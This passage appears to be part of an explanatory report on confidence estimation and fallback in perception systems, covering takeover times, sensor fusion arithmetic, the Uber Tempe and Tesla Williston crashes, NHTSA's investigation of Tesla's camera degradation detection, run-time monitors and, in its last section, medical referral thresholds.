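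Stability checks did help in two situations where changes to the image had distorted the network's confidence. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, they found errors better than the gap between the two largest logits did, but they had no such advantage on kinds of damage that Kalita and Singh had not used to tune the method. They also helped against deliberate attacks, in which someone alters pixels too slightly to notice in order to change the label. For the weakest attack tested, the stability score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The MCP reached only 0.37, because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, though far fewer of those attacks changed the label.

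## Warnings, false alarms and fallback in road vehicles

A warning prevents a crash only if a person or another part of the car can respond in time. Engineers call that response the fallback. As a fallback, the car can brake, slow down, rely on another sensor or hand over to a person.

The driver is the fallback in a supervised (Level 2) car, but a driverless car has nobody to hand over to. The Cybercab taxis that Tesla put into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). After a failure, a driverless car still needs enough working sensors and software to slow down and find a safe place to stop.

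Stopping isn't always safe. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports that a Model 3 was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, with its driver assistance on, before a fatal rear-end collision. A nearly identical death had occurred in Florida a few weeks earlier. Slowing down is often a better first response, because it does little harm if the warning is false and helps a lot if it is real. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 70 metres to stop from 70 mph, but only 29 metres from 45 mph.

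### How fast drivers take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator, by timing the driver's first response after the car signals them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*. The mean takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but the means for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, and when the signal was a sound or vibration instead of only a visual message. They took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else.

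Many of these tests involved an imminent collision, which makes people hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let drivers take over at their own pace at 70 mph. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, but the slowest needed about 26 seconds. Regaining steady steering takes longer still, and drivers in a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014) needed 35 to 40 seconds.

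These times limit how fast a car can safely travel in fog. If the camera can detect an obstacle at distance d, the car has to cover the response time t at speed v and then brake at a rate a, all within that distance:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

The table assumes that the camera can detect an obstacle at 60 metres, that the software takes half a second, and that the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

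| Who responds | Response time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5 s | 57 mph |
| Driver, mean of the 129 studies | 2.7 s | 35 mph |
| Driver who was reading, median | 6.1 s | 20 mph |

A supervised car doing 65 mph in such fog has to warn the driver when visibility gets worse, even though the road ahead may still be empty, because a warning given only once an obstacle appears would come too late.

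The table also assumes that the car warns the driver. After a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem without help, and people who supervise a system that usually works tend to stop paying attention. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. FSD is Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also drives on city streets. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

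A camera in the cabin can check whether the driver is watching the road. But the release notes for the next major version of FSD, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list less strict driver monitoring in the higher-speed settings. A lapse of attention matters most in those settings, because a faster car travels farther before its driver looks up.

### Requiring two sensors to agree, or acting on either

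A car with two sensors can use one to check the other. Suppose each sensor misses 1 object in 100 and gives 1 false alarm in every 1,000 checks of a clear road. The car could brake when either sensor reports an object, or only when both do.

If the sensors fail independently, a car that brakes when either one reports an object misses only the objects that both sensors miss, which is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A car that brakes only when both report an object misses every object that at least one sensor misses, which is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 1 in 50. However, requiring both reports reduces false alarms from about 1 in 500 checks to 1 in a million.

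Real sensors often fail for the same reason. Suppose that 1% of objects appear in fog and that each sensor misses half of those, plus about 0.5% of the objects in clear air, so its overall miss rate is still 1%. Even if the sensors fail independently within each condition, 25 objects in 10,000 now get past both sensors instead of 1, nearly all of them in fog. The last two rows of the table similarly assume that on 1% of clear-road checks, something such as a patch of shadow gives each sensor a 5% chance of a false alarm.

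| Rule | Missed per 10,000 objects | False alarms per million checks |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Both must agree, independent failures | 199 | 1 |
| Either is enough, independent failures | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both must agree, shared causes | 175 | 25 |
| Either is enough, shared causes | 25 | 1,975 |

Shared causes of error reduce each rule's advantage. Braking on either report still misses fewer objects than one sensor does, but 25 times as many as predicted by the calculation that assumes the sensors fail independently. If the sensors always fail together, the second one adds nothing. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen come close to that, while a camera and a radar share fewer weaknesses.

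The false-alarm rates per check are small, but a car making ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. One sensor alone would give 36 false alarms an hour, and the "either" rule would give 72. Requiring both sensors to agree would reduce this to one every 28 hours if their failures were independent, but to almost one an hour if failures had shared causes. False alarms tend to last for several checks in a row, so there would be fewer separate braking events than false alarms. Nobody would keep using a car that braked needlessly 72 times an hour, which helps explain why the 2016 Tesla needed camera and radar to agree.

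A third sensor eases the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. If the car brakes when any two of three independent sensors report an object, it misses about 3 objects in 10,000 and gives about 3 false alarms per million checks. Alternatively, the car could ease off the accelerator when one sensor reports an object and brake hard only when two do.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car carried radar, lidar and cameras, and detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It was travelling at about 44 mph and could have stopped in a quarter of the distance between them at that point. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a longer series of classifications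 than Corbière's thesis does.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Changing between "other" and vehicle | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian, but each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using the record of where she had been and predicted her movement mainly from the new label. If it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle in the next lane, it predicted that she would travel along that lane. Her last few positions would have shown that she was walking steadily into the car's path. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing.

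Uber's system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, before any hard braking or swerving. The company was worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the system time to check that the hazard was real. By the end of the delay, full braking could no longer prevent the collision. For that case, Uber had designed the car to slow down gently and sound an alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, distracted by her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

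Full braking at 1.2 seconds would have been slightly too late to stop the car, which had about 22 metres left and needed about 26. But it could have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph if the brakes had reached full strength at once. The earlier seconds mattered more, because a label that changes several times in three seconds is itself a warning, and slowing down at that point would have removed the need to identify the object.

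Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and AEB while its software was driving, so the operator was the only fallback during the one-second delay. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

### NHTSA's investigation of unexpected braking

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating Teslas that braked when nothing was in the way, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to take any action. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 reports, about one for every 27 cars.

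The typical report described a car on a fast road with its cruise control, Autopilot or FSD on. The car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the lane ahead was empty. That deceleration ranges from about 1.5 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking, to about 9, which is an emergency stop. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. AEB was not involved, since it is a separate function and gives its own warnings when it brakes.

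NHTSA found no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. The agency therefore judged the hazard low. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

That judgement depends on a driver who can override the mistake. A driverless car would have to detect its own false alarms, and its passengers might have no accelerator to press. The risk also changes if the software can steer. In September 2026 Tesla began releasing a feature that can switch FSD on automatically, even if a person has been driving, when it predicts a crash that AEB may not prevent. FSD can then steer, brake or accelerate. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) notes that Tesla has not published how often it expects this to happen, or how the feature will handle false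 alarms.

According to NHTSA, the complaints rose at the time of a related recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so they don't measure how often the cars braked unnecessarily. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the braking in early 2022, and the number of incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. But NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

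### Tesla's degradation detection and investigation EA26002

When Tesla stopped using radar, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and alert the driver. Because it monitors the cameras' whole view, it could in principle give a warning even when FSD has missed an object and there is no confidence score to check.

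NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's degradation detection system works. The investigation covers a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, in which a Tesla using FSD struck a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the system the next day.

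NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, covering four reported crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) defined the alleged defect as a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". When NHTSA closed this phase on 18 March 2026, its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defined the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The focus had shifted from how FSD behaved in poor visibility to whether it could recognise poor visibility and warn the driver in time.

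On the same day, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more thorough stage that often comes before a recall. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles with FSD from model years 2016 to 2026, including the Model S, X, 3 and Y and the Cybertruck. NHTSA counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

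In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's replies of more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again missed the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and its monitor thus failed together, much like the two sensors whose failures shared causes, and left the driver as the remaining fallback with little or no warning.

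Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it at the time. This implies that the other six would have happened much as they did. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate. The count may also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD on. Nobody outside Tesla can say how often the system warned the driver in time and the driver took over without incident, since those cases would not appear in a list of crashes.

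### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, including several for the figures needed to judge any failure detector. In response to one, Tesla has to give the time from when an obscured stretch of road comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition until the alert, and from the alert until FSD switches off. Tesla also has to list any conditions that the system cannot recognise.

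NHTSA also asks about two versions of the software, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It wants the size of the datasets used to train and test them, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the threshold at which they raise an alarm. It requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where they correctly raised no alarm. The questions about training data suggest that the failsafes are trained models, with errors of their own. NHTSA also asks whether changes meant to reduce false alarms and needless braking caused the system to miss more real cases of poor visibility.

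In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster after a sound than after a purely visual request, which suggests that removing the chime slowed drivers down. Any test results matter because removing the chime could also have made sense if false alarms were so common that drivers had begun to ignore it.

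The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, with questions about whether each is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the cars have. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk answered a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe these claims have less reason to be ready to take over when visibility falls.

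In its letter, NHTSA also asked which cars have a method that Tesla calls direct photon counting and, for each crash, whether it would have improved the detection of objects. Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that the method eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The idea is to give the network the camera sensor's raw readings, before the usual processing turns them into a picture. This could preserve detail that the processing would discard in very bright areas, but it can't recover detail that the sensor never recorded or remove fog or dust from the air.

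The request that drew the most press attention concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone, and wants the emails, test records and data behind it. The title alone doesn't show what the document found. It could describe a few recorded incidents, a test or a proposal.

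Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply, or risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million in total. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, after Tesla asked for more time to find and compile the material. Those eight include the ones about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the details of each crash, driver alerts and false alarms. The other sixteen were still due on 12 August.

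The public can learn little from Tesla's earlier replies. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one reply has no public version because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of it. Tesla also requested confidentiality for the marked parts of two submissions, one about 22 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and one about eight (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 9 March 2026). It argued that its submissions reveal how FSD works in reduced visibility and would help competitors. Withholding them prevents outside researchers from checking the claim about three of the nine crashes.

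The investigation was still open in mid-October 2026, when Digital Trends described it, and NHTSA had not concluded that the system was defective. Its concerns so far are based on a small number of crashes, although Tesla's own estimate supports the view that the first version often gave drivers too little help.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Musk argued in an August 2025 post that adding radar or lidar makes a car less safe, because when those sensors disagree with the cameras, the software has to decide which to rely on. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, argued that the camera network had become so good at judging distance and speed that the radar was mostly adding noise. Tesla's radar sometimes reported a stationary object where the road passed under a bridge, and it could lose track of a car that was braking hard. Supporters of using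 only cameras also point out that people drive by sight, on roads built for it, and that every additional sensor costs money and needs maintenance.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, makes the opposite case, that cameras, lidar and radar complement one another. The version of its system that it presented in 2024 has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar supplies its own light so it can measure distance in the dark, and radar measures speed directly and works in rain and fog. Jalopnik criticizes Tesla's camera-only design more bluntly, calling such cars "essentially blind" in sun glare, fog or dust.

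Musk may not be completely opposed to radar. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, relays a report by Electrek that he overruled engineers who had warned about rain and sunlight. He reportedly also conceded in a private message that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no good enough radar was available. This account is second-hand and may omit qualifications in the original message.

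Musk is right that disagreement between sensors forces a choice, and the arithmetic shows that either simple rule makes one kind of error more common. But removing a sensor removes the evidence that one of them is wrong, without resolving the disagreement. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the car can at least slow down, while a car with only the camera would have no signal to do so.

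The crash record doesn't settle the dispute. The crashes in EA26002 involved a system that relies only on cameras. Some of the unexpected braking coincided with the loss of radar, which counts against the claim that radar was the main cause of false braking. But the Teslas at Williston and Delray Beach had radar, and the car in Tempe had lidar as well. Their software either required agreement between sensors or misinterpreted the sensor data. A fair test would compare cars with and without radar on the same roads in the same weather. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar evidence, including any comparisons across sensor configurations and the distances at which the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

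### Run-time monitors for driving perception

Tesla's failsafes are run-time monitors, software that checks a perception network while the car is driving. Some monitors check the network's input, as Tesla's do, while others check its internal values or whether its output makes sense over time. A monitor that checked the output over time would have detected the changing labels in Tempe.

The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception* (2025) learns which driving conditions make a detector unreliable and expresses them as rules that a person can read. An engineer can check why the monitor raised an alarm and compare the rules with the car's ODD. In tests on recordings of real traffic, the monitor let the car keep driving while preventing more hazardous situations than earlier monitors did. But rules about conditions can't catch an error that occurs in good weather on an ordinary road.

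Monitors that read the network's internal values could catch some of those errors. In 2024, Yatbaz and colleagues found that the early layers of lidar detectors, which still hold fine detail from the sensor, gave better evidence of errors than the last layer, which most earlier monitors had used. Reading the early layers takes more computation, though, and the monitor has to keep up with the detector.

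Such evidence is hard to turn into a usable warning. Suppose a monitor flagged 90% of the 918 frames in which the lidar detector in *TRIM* missed a road user, and 10% of the other 5,101. It would raise 826 correct warnings and 510 false ones. Only 2% of the frames it accepted would contain a missed road user, compared with 15% of all frames. But it would accept only 78% of frames, so the car would spend more than a fifth of its time in fallback. A driver who received that many warnings would soon ignore them, and a driverless taxi could hardly complete a trip.

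Waiting for several flagged frames in a row reduces false warnings. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a false flag, three in a row would occur only once in 1,000 times. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a false flag in one makes a false flag in the next much more likely. Waiting also leaves less time to react. In the earlier example of the stopped car, where 1.4 seconds of misses lead to a crash, a monitor that waits for three flagged frames leaves 1.1 seconds. That may be enough for automatic braking at low speed, but it is less than half the average time a driver needs to take over.

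## Would a confidence score have prevented the 2016 crash?

Adding a confidence score to the car's camera software would probably not have prevented the crash. The software was designed to detect the backs of vehicles, the car braked automatically only when the camera and radar agreed, and its emergency braking was not designed for crossing traffic. A score would not have changed any of this. McAllister and colleagues, however, propose that all the software from camera to brakes should take uncertainty into account, which goes further than adding a score to one network.

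### Passing uncertainty from camera to brakes

McAllister and colleagues argue that a car can crash even if every component stays within its own error limit, because errors accumulate along the chain. Each component should therefore output probabilities instead of a single answer, and the next component should accept them as input. The decision layer can then weigh the possible outcomes before it acts.

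In their example of an oncoming car about to turn, the perception layer detects the car but misses its flashing indicator, or the fact that it is in the turning lane. The paper gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the perception layer gives a 30% chance that the indicator is flashing, and that cars turn 90% of the time when it is and 5% of the time when it isn't. The prediction layer then calculates the chance of a turn:

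0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305

If the perception layer passed on only its best guess, "not flashing", the estimated chance of a turn would be 0.05. Suppose that a turn leads to a collision unless the self-driving car slows down, and that the loss is 1,000 units for a collision and 100 for slowing down. The expected loss from driving on is 305 units if the perception layer passes on its probabilities and 50 if it passes on only the label. The car therefore slows down only when it receives the probabilities, although the perception layer makes the same mistake in both cases.

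Passing uncertainty along the chain doesn't help if the network is confidently wrong, because it only preserves uncertainty already in the network's output. If the network gave a flashing indicator a 1% chance instead of 30%, the expected cost of driving on would be about 59 units, and the car wouldn't slow down.

If the penalty for slowing down were 20 units instead of 100, the car would slow for every oncoming vehicle, even one with no sign of an indicator. McAllister and colleagues point out that a car designed only to avoid collisions would never move.

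In 2017 this was a research proposal with several unsolved problems. Passing on many samples of the perception layer's output was too slow for a moving car. As far as McAllister and colleagues knew, nobody had studied how a prediction layer should handle uncertain input. The available approximations could also understate uncertainty.

The argument applies to Williston only if a perception error caused the crash and the network's uncertainty was high when it made that error. The car must also have been able to distinguish that uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty about the sky, and to brake in time.

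### A perception error or a limit of the design

Perception failed in the sense that the car's systems did not register a truck blocking the road. But NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the defect investigation, concluded that the system was not expected to brake for a crossing truck.

Even a perfect camera network might not have prevented the crash. If it had labelled the trailer as a truck crossing from left to right, the radar would still have been set up to detect vehicles travelling along the road. The braking software would also have had to predict whether the truck would still be in the way when the car arrived. The 2011 research project cited by NHTSA gave the difficulty of predicting how such crashes develop as one reason why automatic brakes were not expected to handle them soon.

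The argument applies better to the car's other route to braking, in which the camera and radar both had to detect an object but the camera did not have to classify it. McAllister and colleagues recommend combining the probabilities from different sensors before making any yes-or-no decision. Weak evidence from the camera and the radar could then together justify slowing down. This would have helped less if Tesla was right that the radar return resembled that of an overhead sign, because such a return is common on a clear road.

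In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the software detected a pedestrian but kept changing its label for her. This crash fits the argument better than Williston does, because software that kept several labels with a probability for each could have allowed for the possibility that she would walk into the car's path.

### Whether the network would have been uncertain

The network's uncertainty about the side of a trailer would have depended on its training images. NHTSA describes a large set of pictures of the backs of vehicles. If some of those pictures also showed trucks from the side, without labels, they would have trained the network to classify those trucks as background, and more such pictures would have raised its confidence in that error. If none did, the trailer would have been unfamiliar, and epistemic uncertainty should have been high.

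That uncertainty was also hard to measure in time. Kendall and Gal's fast method, learned variance, covers only aleatoric uncertainty, and their dropout sampling took 7.5 seconds per image at their reported speed.

The evidence that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images is also weaker for a case like this. Kendall and Gal used indoor rooms as their unfamiliar images, a much bigger change from road scenes than a familiar kind of vehicle seen from another side. Bungert and colleagues made a closer comparison by holding back some skin-lesion subtypes from training, and the confidence score was almost useless there.

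A network that estimates distance might have done better than one that assigns labels. Kendall and Gal expect such a network to be very uncertain about a featureless wall, and the side of a white trailer is similar. McAllister and colleagues show a picture in which a network using two cameras misjudged the distance to a car's reflective window but gave a high uncertainty there. Their argument depends on this behaviour, but one picture doesn't show how often it happens.

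### Telling a trailer from the sky

A clear sky is featureless, like the side of a white trailer, so a network that is uncertain about the trailer's distance may be just as uncertain about the sky around it. The car can't ignore uncertain areas above the horizon, because most of the trailer's side would have appeared there. According to the NTSB, the trailer's underside scraped the car's hood at a height of about three feet (0.9 metres), so most of the side was higher than a camera behind the windscreen.

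Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second for uncertain pale areas ahead. It flags 90% of the frames in which a trailer blocks the road and 1% of all other frames. If a driver meets such a trailer once in 10,000 hours of driving, and it is in view for three seconds, the monitor raises 27 correct flags and about 3.6 million false ones over those 10,000 hours. To limit false flags to one every 100 hours, it could wrongly flag only one frame in 3.6 million.

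The car's movement could help software tell a trailer from the sky. At 74 mph, a trailer 132 metres away is 99 metres away a second later and looks a third larger, while the sky doesn't grow. Software could therefore ignore any uncertain area that doesn't grow as the car approaches. But overhead signs and bridges also grow, and the car travels 33 metres during each second of observation.

### The time available for braking

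At 74 mph (33.1 metres per second), a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs this distance to stop:

33.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 78 m

Braking has to begin at least 78 metres before the trailer, a distance the car covers in 2.4 seconds at full speed. If the software takes half a second to respond, it needs the evidence while the trailer is still about 95 metres away. McAllister and colleagues give the typical range of lidar as about 100 metres, so even a car with lidar would have had little time to spare.

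The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, but a truck can be in view before it enters the car's path. Trucks often wait in a turning lane or a gap in the median without pulling out, and a car that braked hard for all of them would be unusable.

The damage to the trailer shows roughly when the truck entered the car's path. The NTSB calculated that the car hit the trailer about 45 feet (13.8 metres) behind the front of the truck, so the front had gone that far past the car's line of travel. Before reaching that line, the front had crossed the 12-foot left lane of the eastbound road and half of the right lane, about 18 feet (5.5 metres) in total. The table gives the timing for four assumed truck speeds, treating the truck's path as straight and at right angles to the road.

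| Truck speed | Front enters the eastbound lanes | Front reaches the Tesla's line of travel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 8.6 s before impact | 6.2 s before impact |
| 10 mph | 4.3 s | 3.1 s |
| 15 mph | 2.9 s | 2.1 s |
| 20 mph | 2.2 s | 1.5 s |

The software needed 2.9 seconds to stop the car, including the half-second delay. With the truck moving at 10 mph, a system that responded when the truck entered the eastbound lanes would have had more than a second to spare. One that waited until the truck reached the Tesla's line of travel would have had 0.2 seconds to spare. With the truck moving at 20 mph, neither system could have stopped the car in time.

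Braking that began 1.5 seconds before the car reached the trailer would have reduced the impact speed to about 45 mph, but that might not have saved the driver. The front of the car passed under the trailer, which struck the roof. The airbags did not deploy until the car hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later. The NTSB thinks the delay was probably because hitting the trailer slowed the car so little.

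Early, gentle slowing would have been more useful, and it is where probabilities have the clearest advantage over labels. A 30% chance that a truck will pull out justifies easing off, though not an emergency stop. Slowing at 2 metres per second squared for three seconds would have brought the car down to 61 mph and cut its stopping distance from 78 metres to 52.

The motorist behind the truck made this kind of prediction. He told investigators that he saw the Tesla for several seconds and thought its driver would need to slow down. The scene closely resembled the hypothetical junction described by McAllister and colleagues, except that in their example the perception layer has detected the oncoming vehicle.

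### Road limits, driver monitoring and better training

Blocking Autopilot on roads with cross traffic would not have required better perception, since the car already had map data. The driver would have had to steer on US-27A, and people who are steering usually look at the road. The truck would still have turned in front of him, and the road was dangerous anyway. The NTSB counted 84 crashes in five years on the ten miles around the junction, four of them fatal.

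Closer monitoring of the driver might also have prevented the crash, depending on when the warnings came. The driver's last recorded action, changing the set speed, came 111 seconds before the impact. NHTSA lists use of the speed control among the signs of engagement that the car monitored, so this action probably restarted the timer for the warnings. Under Tesla's September 2016 update, the first warning on such a road came after two minutes if no vehicle was ahead, so the crash would have happened nine seconds before the warning.

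The NTSB describes a stricter United Nations rule, expected to take effect in early 2018, that required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled switch-off after a minute. Under that rule, the car would have warned the driver about 96 seconds before the impact and started to switch off Autopilot about 51 seconds before it. But he might have touched the wheel and gone back to whatever he was doing, which is an argument for using a camera to check where drivers are looking.

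Driver monitoring helps less when a hazard develops quickly. NHTSA found that most of the Autopilot crashes it reviewed developed in less than three or four seconds. Even a quick warning about inattention may come too late, so the driver has to be watching already.

Training the camera network on side views would have filled the gap NHTSA described, but it would not by itself have changed the radar or the braking rule. The system also has to keep detecting an object from frame to frame, and the Model 3 at Delray Beach did not detect the truck consistently enough to brake.

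McAllister and colleagues also suggest training the whole system together, based on how well the car drives. A perception network trained on its own may learn to outline clouds as accurately as it identifies the vehicle ahead, because both count equally towards its score. Training the whole system together should help the network learn more about the objects that affect driving. This requires a lot of data, and the system can't learn about situations missing from that data.

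### Emergency braking for crossing vehicles since 2016

Mobileye had planned to detect vehicles turning across a car's path, starting in 2018. According to *AEB Car-to-Car*, from the European safety-testing programme Euro NCAP, the programme added a points-scoring test of a related ability in 2020, in which a car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, and another in 2023, in which a car drives straight into the path of a crossing vehicle. These dates don't show when carmakers first sold the function.

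In the 2020 test, the test car is the one that turns, as the truck did at Williston. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) lists speeds of 10 to 25 km/h for the turning car and 30 to 60 km/h for the oncoming one. A truck with a system that worked in this situation might have stopped before entering the Tesla's lane. But success at these speeds is little evidence of how a car would perform on a highway. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in 3.4 metres from 25 km/h, but needs 78 metres from the Tesla's speed.

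The 2023 test is closer to the Williston crash, because the front of the test car would hit the side of the crossing vehicle. But the target represents a car, so the test doesn't show whether a system can detect a high trailer with open space beneath it. Euro NCAP now also varies its test conditions to encourage reliable performance on real roads.

A good Euro NCAP score doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid a crash. Euro NCAP warns that in difficult situations the brakes may act too weakly or too late to prevent one, although they may greatly reduce the speed of impact. Points awarded on a test track also don't measure how often a car would brake for crossing vehicles on real roads.

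### Remedies that need no camera

The NTSB recommended vehicle-to-vehicle radio, citing a simulation in which 19% to 35% of straight crossing crashes at junctions were preventable if both vehicles had it. But the radio rule that NHTSA proposed in 2017 left out heavy trucks, so it would not have covered the truck at Williston.

A guard along the side of the trailer could have stopped the car from passing underneath. The NTSB doubted that a guard would have changed the outcome at 74 mph, since such guards are typically tested at 35 mph. Braking 1.8 seconds before the car reached the trailer would have slowed it to 35 mph. With a guard, braking too late to stop the car could therefore still have made the crash survivable.

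### Objects that nobody listed in advance

The best argument for confidence estimation is that engineers can't anticipate every object a car will meet. Even if they add the sides of trailers to the training data, the car may meet an overturned truck or a load of pipes on the road. Limiting a system to freeways excludes most crossing traffic but not fallen cargo. McAllister and colleagues regard recognising an unfamiliar situation as crucial to safety for this reason. None of the changes aimed specifically at crossing trucks would give the car that ability.

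The Williston crash is a poor example of this problem, because carmakers had documented the difficulty with crossing vehicles five years earlier. The argument is stronger for objects that nobody has thought of, but those are also the hardest cases for a confidence score, because a detector may not score them at all.

Another approach is to look for anything solid above the road surface, whatever its class. This doesn't require a complete list of object classes, but it still requires an estimate of uncertainty, because a pale area could be a surface 90 metres away or open sky. McAllister and colleagues suggest a map of the road ahead that weights each possible object by the probability that it exists and spreads that weight over the places where it might be. A planner using this map could slow the car for a probable obstacle without identifying it.

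"What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?" (2017) described producing a reliable confidence score as an open problem, partly because the calculation was hard to do in real time. The score also depends on having a measurement that differs between a trailer and the sky. Distance is one such measurement, and lidar could provide it, as could a second camera if it can find enough detail on the trailer.

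## Medical diagnosis and referral to a doctor

Most medical images can wait for hours or days, so a network that reads them can fall back on deferring doubtful cases to a doctor. The doctor can study the same image without hurry, compare it with older ones or order another test. But deferral takes up doctors' time and keeps patients waiting, and a system that defers nearly everything saves no work. Some patients can't wait, because a condition such as a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be life-threatening if untreated.

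### Setting the threshold for referral

Much of the evidence comes from screening, which looks for a disease in people who have no symptoms. The simplest deferral rule compares the network's estimated probability of disease, p(x), with a threshold t:

- If p(x) < t, the system treats image x as healthy and no doctor sees it.
- If p(x) ≥ t, a doctor looks at image x.

Some systems add a higher threshold, above which the patient goes straight to further tests. Doctors then see only the cases in between.

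The table gives an invented example for the simple rule. Of 10,000 people screened, 100 have the disease.

| Threshold | Diseased people sent home | Healthy people referred | Total referred | Share of referrals with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 198 | 278 | 29% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 990 | 1,080 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 2,970 | 3,067 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5,940 | 6,039 | 2% |

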